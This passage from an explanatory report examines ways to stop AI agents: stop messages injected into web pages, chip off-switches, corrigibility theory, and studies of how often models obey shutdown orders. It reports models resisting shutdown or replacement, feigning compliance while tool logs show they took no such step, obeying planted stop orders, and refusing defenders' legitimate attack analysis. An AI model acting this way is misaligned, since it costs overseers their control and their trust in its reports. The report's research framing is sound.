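Revoking a key also stops any other agents that share it. If a provider cannot apply a demand selectively, it has to cut off every user, as Anthropic did when it withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide in June 2026. The order behind the withdrawal cited national security, but Perez notes that Mythos 5 had gone to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, so the order took the model away from people who were protecting important systems.

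### Leaving a stop message for the agent to read

A website can also address the agent directly. Attackers already use text in web pages to redirect agents, and KILLBENCH tests whether a website can use the same channel to halt a harmful one. Lee and colleagues tried four kinds of stop message:

- **Command:** The researchers wrote an order to stop in the style of a prompt injection.
- **Legal notice:** This cites real computer-misuse laws and declares automated access off limits.
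- **Optimized string:** An algorithm chose a sequence of characters to make a small Llama model refuse requests.
- **AutoGuard:** An automated search produced a message meant to lead the model to conclude that its task is illegitimate.

To create AutoGuard, the researchers had one language model propose messages and kept 100 that had worked at least once. An algorithm then tried these on several models and selected the message that worked most widely. None of the models used in the search appeared in the final tests.

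A stop message can fail because the agent never reads it, or because the agent reads it and carries on. KILLBENCH measures only the second kind of failure. Lee and colleagues put the message on the second page of every run, so every agent that had not already refused its task saw it. On a real website, an agent may miss the message because it skips the page, cuts off the text or looks only at a screenshot. If half the agents never read the message and 47.1% of the rest comply, fewer than 24% of all agents stop.

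The main measure counts agents that stop as soon as they read the message, before doing anything harmful. It leaves out those that refused beforehand:

halt rate = share of all runs that stop at the message / (1 − share that refuse before reading it)

For example, AutoGuard stopped 71.3% of all runs by an ordinary text-based agent built on Grok-4.3. In about 4% of runs, the agent refused before it reached the message. The halt rate excludes those runs, so it was 74.4%.

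Lee and colleagues gave the 550 harmful prompts to four kinds of agent: an ordinary text-based agent, one instructed to ignore stop messages, one that could also see the pages as images, and one built on the "uncensored" Qwen model. The first three each ran on four models, making 13 combinations. They also gave a GPT-5.2 agent 250 harmless tasks to test how the messages affected legitimate users.

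| Stop message | Average halt rate, 13 combinations | Harmful runs stopped, GPT-5.2 | Harmless tasks completed, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.66% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 49.96% | 22.00% |
| Command | 46.3% | 52.90% | 0.80% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 31.88% | 1.60% |
| Optimized string | 3.7% | 6.12% | 48.39% |

(The third column counts all harmful runs, including those in which GPT-5.2 refused before reading the message.)

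AutoGuard's highest halt rate was 98.11%, against an agent that ran on Grok-4.3 and could see images. But halt rates varied widely between models, averaging 46.2% over the four messages for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Gemma4-31B. When the agent's instructions told it to ignore stop messages, AutoGuard's average fell to 16.4% and the command's to 7.7%. An operator who expects stop messages can therefore prevent most of them from working.

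Each result comes from a single run of the test, so AutoGuard's lead of 0.8 percentage points over the command may be due to chance. KILLBENCH covers only agents that browse the web. Agents that write code, operate a computer or control a robot receive information differently and may respond differently. The researchers also did not check whether an agent that carried on would have succeeded in doing harm.

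### Why a message that stops every reader is not selective

A selective control stops harmful agents and lets the others work. Whether the stop messages take effect depends mostly on whether an agent has read the page, and little on its task. A command to stop is as clear to an agent ordering printer paper as to one stealing customer records, which explains why it stopped nearly all the harmless tasks.

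AutoGuard did somewhat better because it prompts the model to judge the task. It halted 50% of the harmful runs, but it also cut success on harmless tasks by 56.7 percentage points. The optimized string preserved more of the harmless work only because it had little effect on any agent, and it still cut success on those tasks by 30 points.

The damage is larger when harmful agents are rare. Suppose 1,000 agents, all built on GPT-5.2, visit a website that displays AutoGuard, and 10 of them have harmful tasks. At KILLBENCH's rates, the message halts about five of the ten. It also reduces the number of legitimate agents that complete their tasks from about 779 of 990 to about 218, so the website loses about 561 legitimate transactions.

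Lee and colleagues suggest putting the message only on sensitive pages, such as account settings, payment forms and bulk downloads. This reduces the damage to the rest of the site but doesn't make the message any more likely to stop only the right agents. If the invoice agent paid through the bank's website, a message on the payment page would be as likely to stop the 90 correct payments as the 150 wrong ones.

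Stop messages also conflict with efforts to make agents safer. Developers try to prevent agents from obeying instructions in web pages, because attackers can plant malicious ones there. The better they succeed, the fewer agents will obey a website's order to stop. Lee and colleagues regard the messages as a stopgap until websites and agents have an authenticated channel, through which a site could state limits that an agent must honor. An operator who controls the agent could still ignore those limits unless something outside the agent enforced them.

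### Cutting the network or the power

A government or infrastructure operator can go further and disconnect the place where the agent runs, if it has the legal power. Cutting a data center's internet connection would prevent the invoice agent from reaching the bank, but it would also cut off every other customer in the building. An agent working on files stored there could keep running.

Cutting the power stops the computers once any batteries and generators are off too. For the agent, this is a category 0 stop, with no chance to record the payment under way. Every other program in the building stops just as abruptly, and some of them may support a hospital or a payment system. The agent may still resume elsewhere if its harness keeps its records in another data center.

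Both measures require somebody to know where the agent is. Its harness, model and tools may be in three different places, and an outsider may see only the tools. Hugging Face could trace activity to Modal's customer, but shutting down that customer's servers would not have shut down the model running at OpenAI.

### Off-switches built into chips

A switch built into the chip could stop an agent without anyone having to find the building where it runs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop working unless an authorized body keeps renewing their permission. This is another dead man's switch, used because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that may be shielded, offline and in an unknown place.

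Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each block would control a piece of logic that the chip needs. A block works as follows:

1. It generates a random number and sends it to the authorizer, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old one.
3. The block checks the signature and increases its usage allowance.
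4. Each operation that the block permits uses up one unit of the allowance.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops the logic it controls. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on.

A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

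The design works better against stolen or smuggled chips than against a runaway agent. A license covers everything the chip does, so withholding it stops every user's work, although Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models or tasks. Withholding a license is also slow to take effect, because Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, to allow time to restore communications if the network fails. The invoice agent needs only an hour to run, so it would finish long before its chip's license expired. Shorter licenses would stop the agent sooner but would make a network failure more likely to shut down legitimate users.

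Anyone who stole the authorizer's signing key could license chips indefinitely, and destroying every copy of the key would stop the chips permanently. Petrie recommends keeping distributed backups and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key. A flaw in the blocks could also disable licensed chips.

These blocks could not be added to existing chips. New hardware takes years to design and even longer to replace the chips already in use, and the main chipmakers would have to cooperate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement through chips as still largely theoretical. Petrie earlier proposed a version that uses the security hardware in existing chips. It could be ready sooner but would be easier for someone with physical access to the chip to defeat.

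In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) propose slowing a chip as a less drastic alternative to shutting it down. They argue that a full shutdown disables harmless work and creates a single point of failure. Their method restricts resources in the chip's memory system while a model is running. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, reducing one of these resources to an eighth of its normal level cut performance by up to 80%. The chip settled at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, a small fraction of a second.

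Slowing the main cache (the fast memory shared by the whole chip) greatly delayed text generation but had little effect on reading a long prompt. Shrinking the cache mainly delayed the reading instead. An agent alternates between reading and generating text, so an operator would probably need to both slow and shrink the cache.

At 80% less performance, work takes five times as long. If the invoice agent spent all of its 15 seconds per payment running the model, it would make one payment every 75 seconds. In 20 minutes it would send 16 wrong payments ($32,000) instead of 80 ($160,000). But other people's models on the same chip would slow down too, and somebody would still have to stop the agent. The simulations also leave out the time before the restriction applies, when a person or program must detect the problem and the chip must verify that the order is genuine.

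### Agents that run on openly released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's involvement. Removing the download page later doesn't affect the copies people already have, and no provider can withdraw service from an agent that runs on such a copy.

If the copy runs on rented computers, the cloud company can suspend the account or limit its access to AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the customer can move to a cloud company in a less regulated country, and that this measure does not affect computers the customer owns. Even an organization that controls all its weights may struggle to find every copy in use. OpenAI found its last running copy six days after reporting that it had shut the model family down. Nobody has a complete list of the copies of a published model.

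Stop messages are still a weak option. Against the uncensored Qwen agent, AutoGuard halted 39.47% of runs, the command 36.35% and the legal notice 0.16%. Lee and colleagues think that removing the safety training changed how the model treats its user's requests but not its tendency to follow text in web pages. The legal notice failed because it relied on the model's respect for law, which the alteration had removed. Whoever runs such a model can also tell it to ignore stop messages, but KILLBENCH did not test an uncensored model with that instruction.

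Defenders benefit from published weights too. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because it contained real attack commands. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, where no provider could refuse its requests. This also kept the stolen credentials in the attack log from leaving the company.

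A victim still controls its own systems, whichever model the attacker uses. If a thief ran a copy of the invoice agent on a home computer, the bank could still reject the copy's credential or hold its payments. Hugging Face likewise replaced the stolen credentials without yet knowing whether the model using them was a commercial one or a downloaded copy.

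## Whether the agent accepts being stopped

A bank can block a payment whatever the agent does next, but every outside control is easier to use on an agent that doesn't resist it. Perez distinguishes AI agents from escalators and railways because a capable enough agent may act strategically to avoid being stopped.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the original definition of corrigibility, from Nate Soares and colleagues in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, it tends to repair broken safety measures, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as the system develops. For example, an invoice agent that stopped on command but hid returned payments so that nobody would give the command would meet the first condition but fail the second.

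### Why a goal can be a reason to avoid a stop

If the accountant halts the invoice agent after payment 100, the agent pays no more invoices. If its software picks whatever action leads to the most paid invoices, it will favor actions that make a halt less likely, even without a fear of death or an instinct for survival. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The same holds for almost any task, so researchers call staying in operation an instrumentally convergent goal, meaning one that helps with many different final goals.

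*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of how agents respond to decisions about themselves, cites a 2021 mathematical version of the argument that agents will tend to avoid shutdown. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can never leave the shutdown state, most possible reward functions favor avoiding it, because shutdown rules out every other outcome. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that what happens under most possible goals reveals little about how a particular agent will behave, since developers do not choose goals at random.

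Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar later considered only the goals that fit an agent's training, and assumed that all of these were equally likely. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible too, because models apply what they have learned to new situations. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The theorems do show that developers could unintentionally create an incentive to resist being stopped, but only testing can show whether a given model acts on it.

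### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when an agent would do better to leave its off switch alone. In their model, an agent is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The agent wants whatever is best for the human but is unsure of *U*, while the human can tell whether the action is good or bad. The agent has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything the agent thinks possible.
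- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A human who never errs allows the action if *U* is positive and switches the agent off if it is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

Waiting is never worse than the other two, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either way. Suppose the agent gives a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10:

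acting = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad:

waiting = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Waiting beats acting only while *e* is below 0.4. That threshold falls as the agent becomes more confident. When the possible gain and loss are equal, an agent that is sure of its action with probability *p* does better by waiting only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*. The invoice agent sees no sign of a problem at payment 91, so it might be 99% sure of the payment. It would then defer only to a clerk who errs less than once in a hundred decisions.

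If the clerk stops a share *c* of the bad payments and a share *f* of the good ones, the advantage of waiting for approval in this example is 4*c* − 6*f*. The agent gains from going around the clerk only if the clerk blocks so many good payments that 6*f* is greater than 4*c*. If the clerk approves everything, both shares are zero, so the agent has no reason to resist review, but the review doesn't prevent any harm.

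Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

chance that the human allows the action = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/*β*))

A higher *β* means a less reliable human. With *β* at 5, the human chooses wrongly 12% of the time when 10 points are at stake and 45% of the time when one point is at stake. These error rates are optimistic for reviewers of AI agents, given that most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

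Designers could strengthen the incentive to wait by making the agent less sure of what people want. But an agent that is too unsure is of little use, and in the model's simulations this loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions the agent could choose from. An agent also should not always defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say the car should not offer the child an off switch.

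The result also assumes that the human's decision is the agent's only way to learn about *U*. If the agent had another source, it might gain by disabling the switch, consulting that source and then deciding for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the agent and the human each know things the other doesn't, and finds that the agent can then have an incentive to avoid shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational.

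Training methods may add to the problem by making people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people which of two answers is better and don't accept "neither". Someone who sees no clear winner may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, which looks like an error in the data. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that when people's choices appear to contain such errors, deferring to them is never the best option for an agent with no uncertainty about their wishes. They recommend letting people say that two options can't be compared.

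### Keeping interruptions out of what an agent learns

An agent that learns from experience could pick up a habit of avoiding stops without reasoning about them. Suppose a company trains an invoice agent by rewarding it for each payment, and accountants sometimes halt the practice runs. The accountants work only during the day, so daytime runs earn less reward on average, and the agent may learn to work at night.

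Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong addressed this in 2016 with what they called safely interruptible agents. They treated an interruption as something that temporarily forces the agent to behave differently. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize the result, "off-policy" learners still learn the best behavior for their reward, as if nobody had interfered, provided that interruptions stay within certain limits. These learners estimate how well things would go if they took the best actions available, rather than the actions they actually took. Such a learner would judge daytime runs by the reward it could have received without the halt, so it would have no reason to prefer the night.

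The result protects the learning process, but it doesn't show that an agent who already understands its off switch won't interfere with it. It also has limited relevance to most agents built on language models, because their weights usually stay fixed during a run and their reaction to a halt comes from earlier training.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem, as Thorstad presents it, is that an agent able to influence the button will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one. If it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will try to press the button itself.

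Suppose the invoice agent has made 100 payments and its only goal is to maximize the number of invoices paid. If somebody presses the button, the total stays at 100, and otherwise it reaches 240. With a 50% chance of a press, the expected total is 170. Reducing that chance to 10% raises the expected total to 226, so the agent will reduce it if it can.

Thornley's second result is that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. The invoice agent is useful because it prefers paying 240 invoices to paying 100, and that preference also gives it a reason to interfere with the button.

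The first theorem needs six assumptions. Five are common principles of consistent choice, for example that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. The sixth, which is more open to dispute, is that the agent doesn't care about whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

Thorstad argues that a request to stop can change the agent's preferences. For example, his dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he tells it to. A request is evidence that continuing may do harm, and an agent that respects people's wishes will also give weight to the request itself. Thornley doubts that developers could reliably train an aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that they would need to train this aversion separately only if the agent were otherwise willing to ignore people's wishes, even after an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

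Thorstad's reply works better for catastrophes than for everyday halts. An order to stop that gives no reason may be weak evidence. Suppose it raises the invoice agent's estimate of the chance that the account numbers are wrong from 1% to 30%. If a correct payment counts as +1 and a wrong one as −1, the remaining 140 payments have an expected value of 140 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 56, so an agent that treated the order only as evidence would carry on. It would stop only if it also gave enough weight to the order itself.

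Thornley himself proposes building agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length, so that they prefer neither an early nor a late shutdown. In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents this way on small grids, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that postpones its shutdown. The agents learned to divide their runs almost evenly between the possible lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed.

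Thorstad objects that this design makes the agent less useful. If a run lasts two steps unless the agent extends it to five, the agent chooses between the two lengths at random, however many coins it could collect in the longer run. An invoice agent built this way might end its run at payment 100 even though nothing is wrong.

### Ranking the stop above every other goal

Another approach is to reward obedience so highly that no task can outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues show why an ordinary reward isn't enough. Suppose obeying a stop is worth 50 points and each paid invoice is worth one. If the agent is told to stop after payment 100, the remaining 140 invoices are worth more than obeying, so it carries on. It would obey only once fewer than 50 invoices were left. A larger reward takes more tasks to outweigh, but a long enough list will always do so.

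An infinite reward for obeying instructions fails differently. Adding 1 or 140 to infinity gives the same total, so an obedient agent could no longer tell good work from bad.

Benavoli and colleagues keep two separate scores, one for complying with the current instruction about shutdown and one for the task. The agent compares its options on compliance first and considers the task only if two options comply equally well. For an agent that processes invoices, for example, no number of invoices can outweigh an instruction to stop, but the agent can still distinguish a correct payment from a wrong one while it is running.

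The first score must depend on what the human has asked for, because an agent that always valued being off would shut itself down without an order, and one that always valued being on would resist shutdown. This is difficult to learn from examples, because a model trained on data that don't record the instruction will learn whichever preference is more common. Benavoli and colleagues recommend building the ranking in and letting the agent learn only about the task.

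Benavoli and colleagues assume that the value of obeying a stop doesn't depend on the task. That suits an emergency stop, but it means the agent will also stop halfway through an action that is dangerous to leave unfinished. They accept this as long as the surrounding system can reach a safe state, as when a human pilot takes over from an autopilot. The bigger difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to give a language model such a ranking, which they leave to future work. Telling a model that one instruction outranks another doesn't guarantee that it will act accordingly.

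Strict rankings also work badly under uncertainty. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all. An order to stop is clearer, but the agent still has to know whether someone with authority gave it.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a similar ranking, which puts obeying commands and keeping the off switch working above the task. It also shows that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent. The invoice agent could obey every order to stop and still send $300,000 to strangers if nobody told it to stop.

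### Making shutdown the agent's goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. The aim is for the AI to switch itself off if it becomes dangerously capable, as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability could get out of it, and the shutdown button is just outside. For example, the designers could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down as soon as it visits. If the AI ever gained unrestricted access to the internet, it could immediately achieve its main goal of being shut down. Until then, the best it can do is the work people have given it.

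Conitzer shows that this would prevent a dangerous AI from ever being built if four conditions hold:

1. Every dangerous level of ability lies above a lower level that is enough to reach the button.
2. Developers build and test an AI between those two levels before they build a dangerous one.
3. That AI does press the button at once.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

He calls these assumptions "rather strong". Designers may overlook a dangerous ability, or progress may jump past the level at which the valve should open. The AI may have learned some other goal in training, or it may delay its shutdown to finish its work. It might also do damage to bring about its shutdown. After a shutdown, developers could be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, which would defeat the purpose. If people had come to depend on the AI, its sudden shutdown could be harmful.

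An agent that seeks shutdown also breaks Thornley's rule against causing the button to be pressed. Conitzer accepts this because the valve is a backup for systems that turn out more powerful than expected. The valve would not have helped in the invoice case, because using corrupted account numbers doesn't require any dangerous ability.

### What developers ask of their models

Some developers address shutdown in the principles they publish for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model not to undermine the ability of the people responsible for it to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may disagree openly, but it should not use deception or sabotage. OpenAI's Model Spec says that its models must not adopt self-preservation or avoiding shutdown as goals of their own.

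Both documents describe what the developers aim for in training. Neither gives a mathematical ranking like the one Benavoli and colleagues propose, or shows how often a model complies.

### How often current models stop when told to

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance by inserting an order to stop into records of ordinary programming work. The records came from 50 tasks in each of two coding benchmarks and 50 sessions between real developers and an agent. Each of seven models received six versions of the order at ten points in each record, for 63,000 tests in total. The model could stop, ask to postpone, refuse, or first request a check of the order's digital signature, which showed whether the trusted operator had sent it.

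The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one benchmark, 3.6% on the other and 1.4% in the developer sessions. Older models did far worse in Munirathinam's experiment, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped. But even with a low failure rate, at least one agent is likely to carry on if there are enough of them. If a company ordered 100 agents to stop and each had an independent 3.6% chance of carrying on, there would be less than a 3% chance that they all stopped.

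Biyani and colleagues also ran a version without the signature check, in which the order was unsigned text. In a third test, they planted a false order in files and query results that the agent read while working, and the correct response was to carry on. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the higher failure rate.

| Model | Failed to obey a genuine order, signature check available | Failed to obey a genuine order, no check | Obeyed a planted order (of 32) |
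|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without the signature check, the models that were best at obeying genuine orders also tended to obey planted ones. Fable 5 ignored 31 of the 32 planted orders but also failed to obey almost a quarter of the genuine ones. With the check, it obeyed every genuine order on this benchmark. The signature may not explain the whole improvement, because in that version the agent was also told that it had a trusted operator and reminded how to verify an order.

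Some models carried on even after the signature check had confirmed an order. These cases made up 61% of the failures in the developer sessions, but less than 1% of all tests there. The models' stated reasons included putting the task first and being nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench 2, the most common stated reason was that the order looked suspicious. Most of those cases came from Qwen, which seldom asked for the signature check that would have shown whether the order was genuine. The stated reasons may not be what drove the models' behavior.

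The wording of the order strongly affected compliance. In the version without the check, models failed to comply with 31% of orders on Terminal-Bench 2 that mentioned a nearly exhausted budget, compared with 3% of those that said a human overseer had requested an emergency halt. Kimi K3 treated one budget warning as a reason to finish quickly. An operator should therefore give a plain order to stop, with nothing that sounds like a deadline.

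In the same version, 77% of the failures on the two benchmarks were silent: the model continued the task without refusing or asking for more time. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

The study tested only programming work, and it blocked the models' commands, so a model could agree to stop without having to shut anything down. It also could not detect an agent that discouraged people from giving the order. Models may behave better when they recognize a test. Two other models that judged the records found the developer sessions harder to identify as tests than the benchmark tasks, so the results from the developer sessions may be a better guide to ordinary use.

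### Why other tests find more resistance

Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates when the agent had some say in the outcome. A simulated human asked an agent to decide something about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or give up access to a system. Across 15 models and 142 scenarios, the agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse such an outcome in 26.4% of runs. In 70% of those runs, or about 18% of all runs, the human did not get what they needed.

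The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet in *ShutdownMod*, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to obey at most 1.1% of orders when it could check the signature. The two studies measure different things. Biyani and colleagues gave a direct order, while Zhang and colleagues often left the decision to the agent and designed many of the scenarios to encourage self-preservation. Their rate covers replacement, retraining and restrictions as well as shutdown. A model that reliably obeys orders to stop may therefore still judge poorly whether it should keep running.

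The agent's resistance also depended on what it stood to lose. It blocked the outcome in 24% of runs when threatened with deletion, but in only 12% when threatened with restrictions. It resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, in 69% of runs. A company that withdraws an agent's tools as a milder substitute for a halt may therefore meet resistance, which is a reason to withdraw them at the gateway instead of asking the agent to give them up.

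Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by what an agent does and make no claim about its intentions. In 43% of self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation, but the tool log showed that it had never taken the step it promised to take or claimed to have taken.

Misaligned behavior can also appear when nobody is trying to provoke it. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in realistic situations with harmless requests and working software, and found that risky actions of various kinds were common across models. Results varied considerably with the agent's assigned role and with whether the scenario appeared real. Instructions to behave safely did not reliably prevent risky actions. A language model both wrote the scenarios and judged the responses, so the rates depend partly on which actions it classed as risky, although people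 checked a sample of its judgments.

In tests designed so that stopping would leave a task unfinished, some models have resisted being stopped most of the time. Conflicting instructions explain part of this, since Thorstad reports that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once researchers told them exactly how to comply.

### Stopping for the wrong person

The agent that shut itself down for a stranger with its owner's display name had the opposite fault, because it stopped without establishing who was asking. A display name is poor identification, since many services let anyone choose any name. Training an agent to obey stops more readily would make this mistake more likely. The planted orders in *ShutdownMod* show the same weakness in current models, as do the web pages that Lee and colleagues used to halt agents doing harmless work.

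A supplier's competitor could stop the invoice agent by sending an invoice containing the words "emergency halt", leaving the other suppliers unpaid. A thief could stop an agent that was checking for fraud.

A digital signature checked by software outside the model protects against fake stop orders better than the agent's own judgment does, because an impostor can't produce the signature by copying the operator's name or writing style. The order should also name the run and include a number that the operator uses only once, so that nobody can reuse a genuine order later.

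When the agent can't verify an order to stop, it could pause before its next payment and ask the operator through a separate channel whether the order is genuine. The pause would delay the agent by a few minutes if the order were false, and would prevent further payments in the meantime if it were genuine. But anyone able to send such messages could keep interrupting the agent, so the company would need to limit how often an unverified order can pause it. A signed order should need no such limit, and the harness can carry it out without involving the model.

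## Who may order a stop

A digital signature shows who sent an order to stop, but not whether the sender had the right to give it. For the invoice agent, the company can authorize the accountant in advance to halt the run. The bank can hold a payment if its contract or banking law allows it. A supplier waiting for money has no authority over the agent, and a government agency has authority only if a law grants it.

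### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a kill switch is only part of what is needed to stop a dangerous machine, and divides the problem into four questions. The table applies them to an escalator and the invoice agent.

| Question | Escalator | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can be stopped? | The steps, with one button | The model, the harness, the agent's access to the bank and the queued payments, which different organizations control |
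| Who may stop it? | Anyone nearby | The accountant, under company rules, and the bank, under its contract |
| On what evidence? | Somebody is caught in the steps | An account number doesn't match the supplier file |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Any rider's | Mainly the company's, though a supplier or a stranger with an unexpected $2,000 may notice first |

Whether evidence is good and whether it can trigger a stop are separate questions. If a supplier phones during the run to say that its money hasn't arrived, the call is good evidence, but it won't stop the agent if the company acts only on reports from its own staff. Perez finds that almost all AI laws similarly rely on what the regulated company knows. A company that rents access to a model can't inspect it, so it depends on the provider for information. Airlines also depend on manufacturers for information, but they employ their own engineers,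 and independent investigators examine accidents.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also studied what happened when AI systems caused harm. In May 2026 the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, held 1,480 incidents. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer the questions separately for the other 1,400. After Perez excluded cases where AI was only incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

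In 972 of these cases, or 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In the other 241, an institution usually stopped it. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. A built-in technical cutoff, the closest thing to a kill switch, stopped the system in only 32.

The definition of a stop is strict. In 2016 a security robot at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count this as a stop, because the harm was already over.

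Perez then found that a stop was possible in principle in all 972 cases. In 340 of them, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, either the legal authority or the technology to stop it was missing.

| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
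| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

(The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 incidents in different ways.)

US courts used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. After journalists documented racial disparities in its scores, no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it, though courts could have stopped using it.

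For agents, the missing element was usually technical. But of the 30 agents without the necessary technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents, so this is weak evidence about systems like the invoice agent. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, one of them a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022.

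Stops were more common for agents (32% of incidents) than for systems that assist a human decision (23%) or for non-agentic tools (18%). Perez can't tell whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or whether those machines are more dangerous.

The two language models gave the same answer in 91% of incidents on whether AI was central to the harm, in 80% on what had stopped the system, and in 60% on whether a stop was feasible. The 80% is less impressive than it looks. Most incidents involved no stop, so two coders who usually gave that answer would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

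kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for agreement on what had stopped the system. This implies that chance would have produced agreement in about 63% of incidents, since (0.80 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63) = 0.46. Kappa was only 0.32 for feasibility.

Perez used rules fixed in advance to resolve most disagreements and personally decided those about agents or physical harm. The models could also agree on a wrong answer. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder and more serious incidents on which they had agreed and changed the answer for five.

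The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less certain, because Perez has no agreement rate for it. The split also depends heavily on one coding rule, under which harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, counted as a gap in the law. Platforms can't reliably screen out such content in advance, so another researcher might classify many of these cases as missing technology.

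The database also contains only incidents that somebody reported. An accountant who quietly halts a faulty agent is unlikely to appear in it, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often people fail to stop AI systems in general. The study probably undercounts built-in cutoffs too, because a cutoff that works in time leaves little harm to report.

### What existing laws require

Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Three of those cover an AI system in operation, and the other four target a service or its use. Perez did not include laws on older activities that now use AI, such as the EU's rules on algorithmic trading.

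| Rule | Who acts | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 14(4)(d) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | That person's judgment | The person can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output |
| EU AI Act, article 14(4)(e) | The person overseeing a high-risk system | That person's judgment | A stop button or similar procedure halts the system in a safe state |
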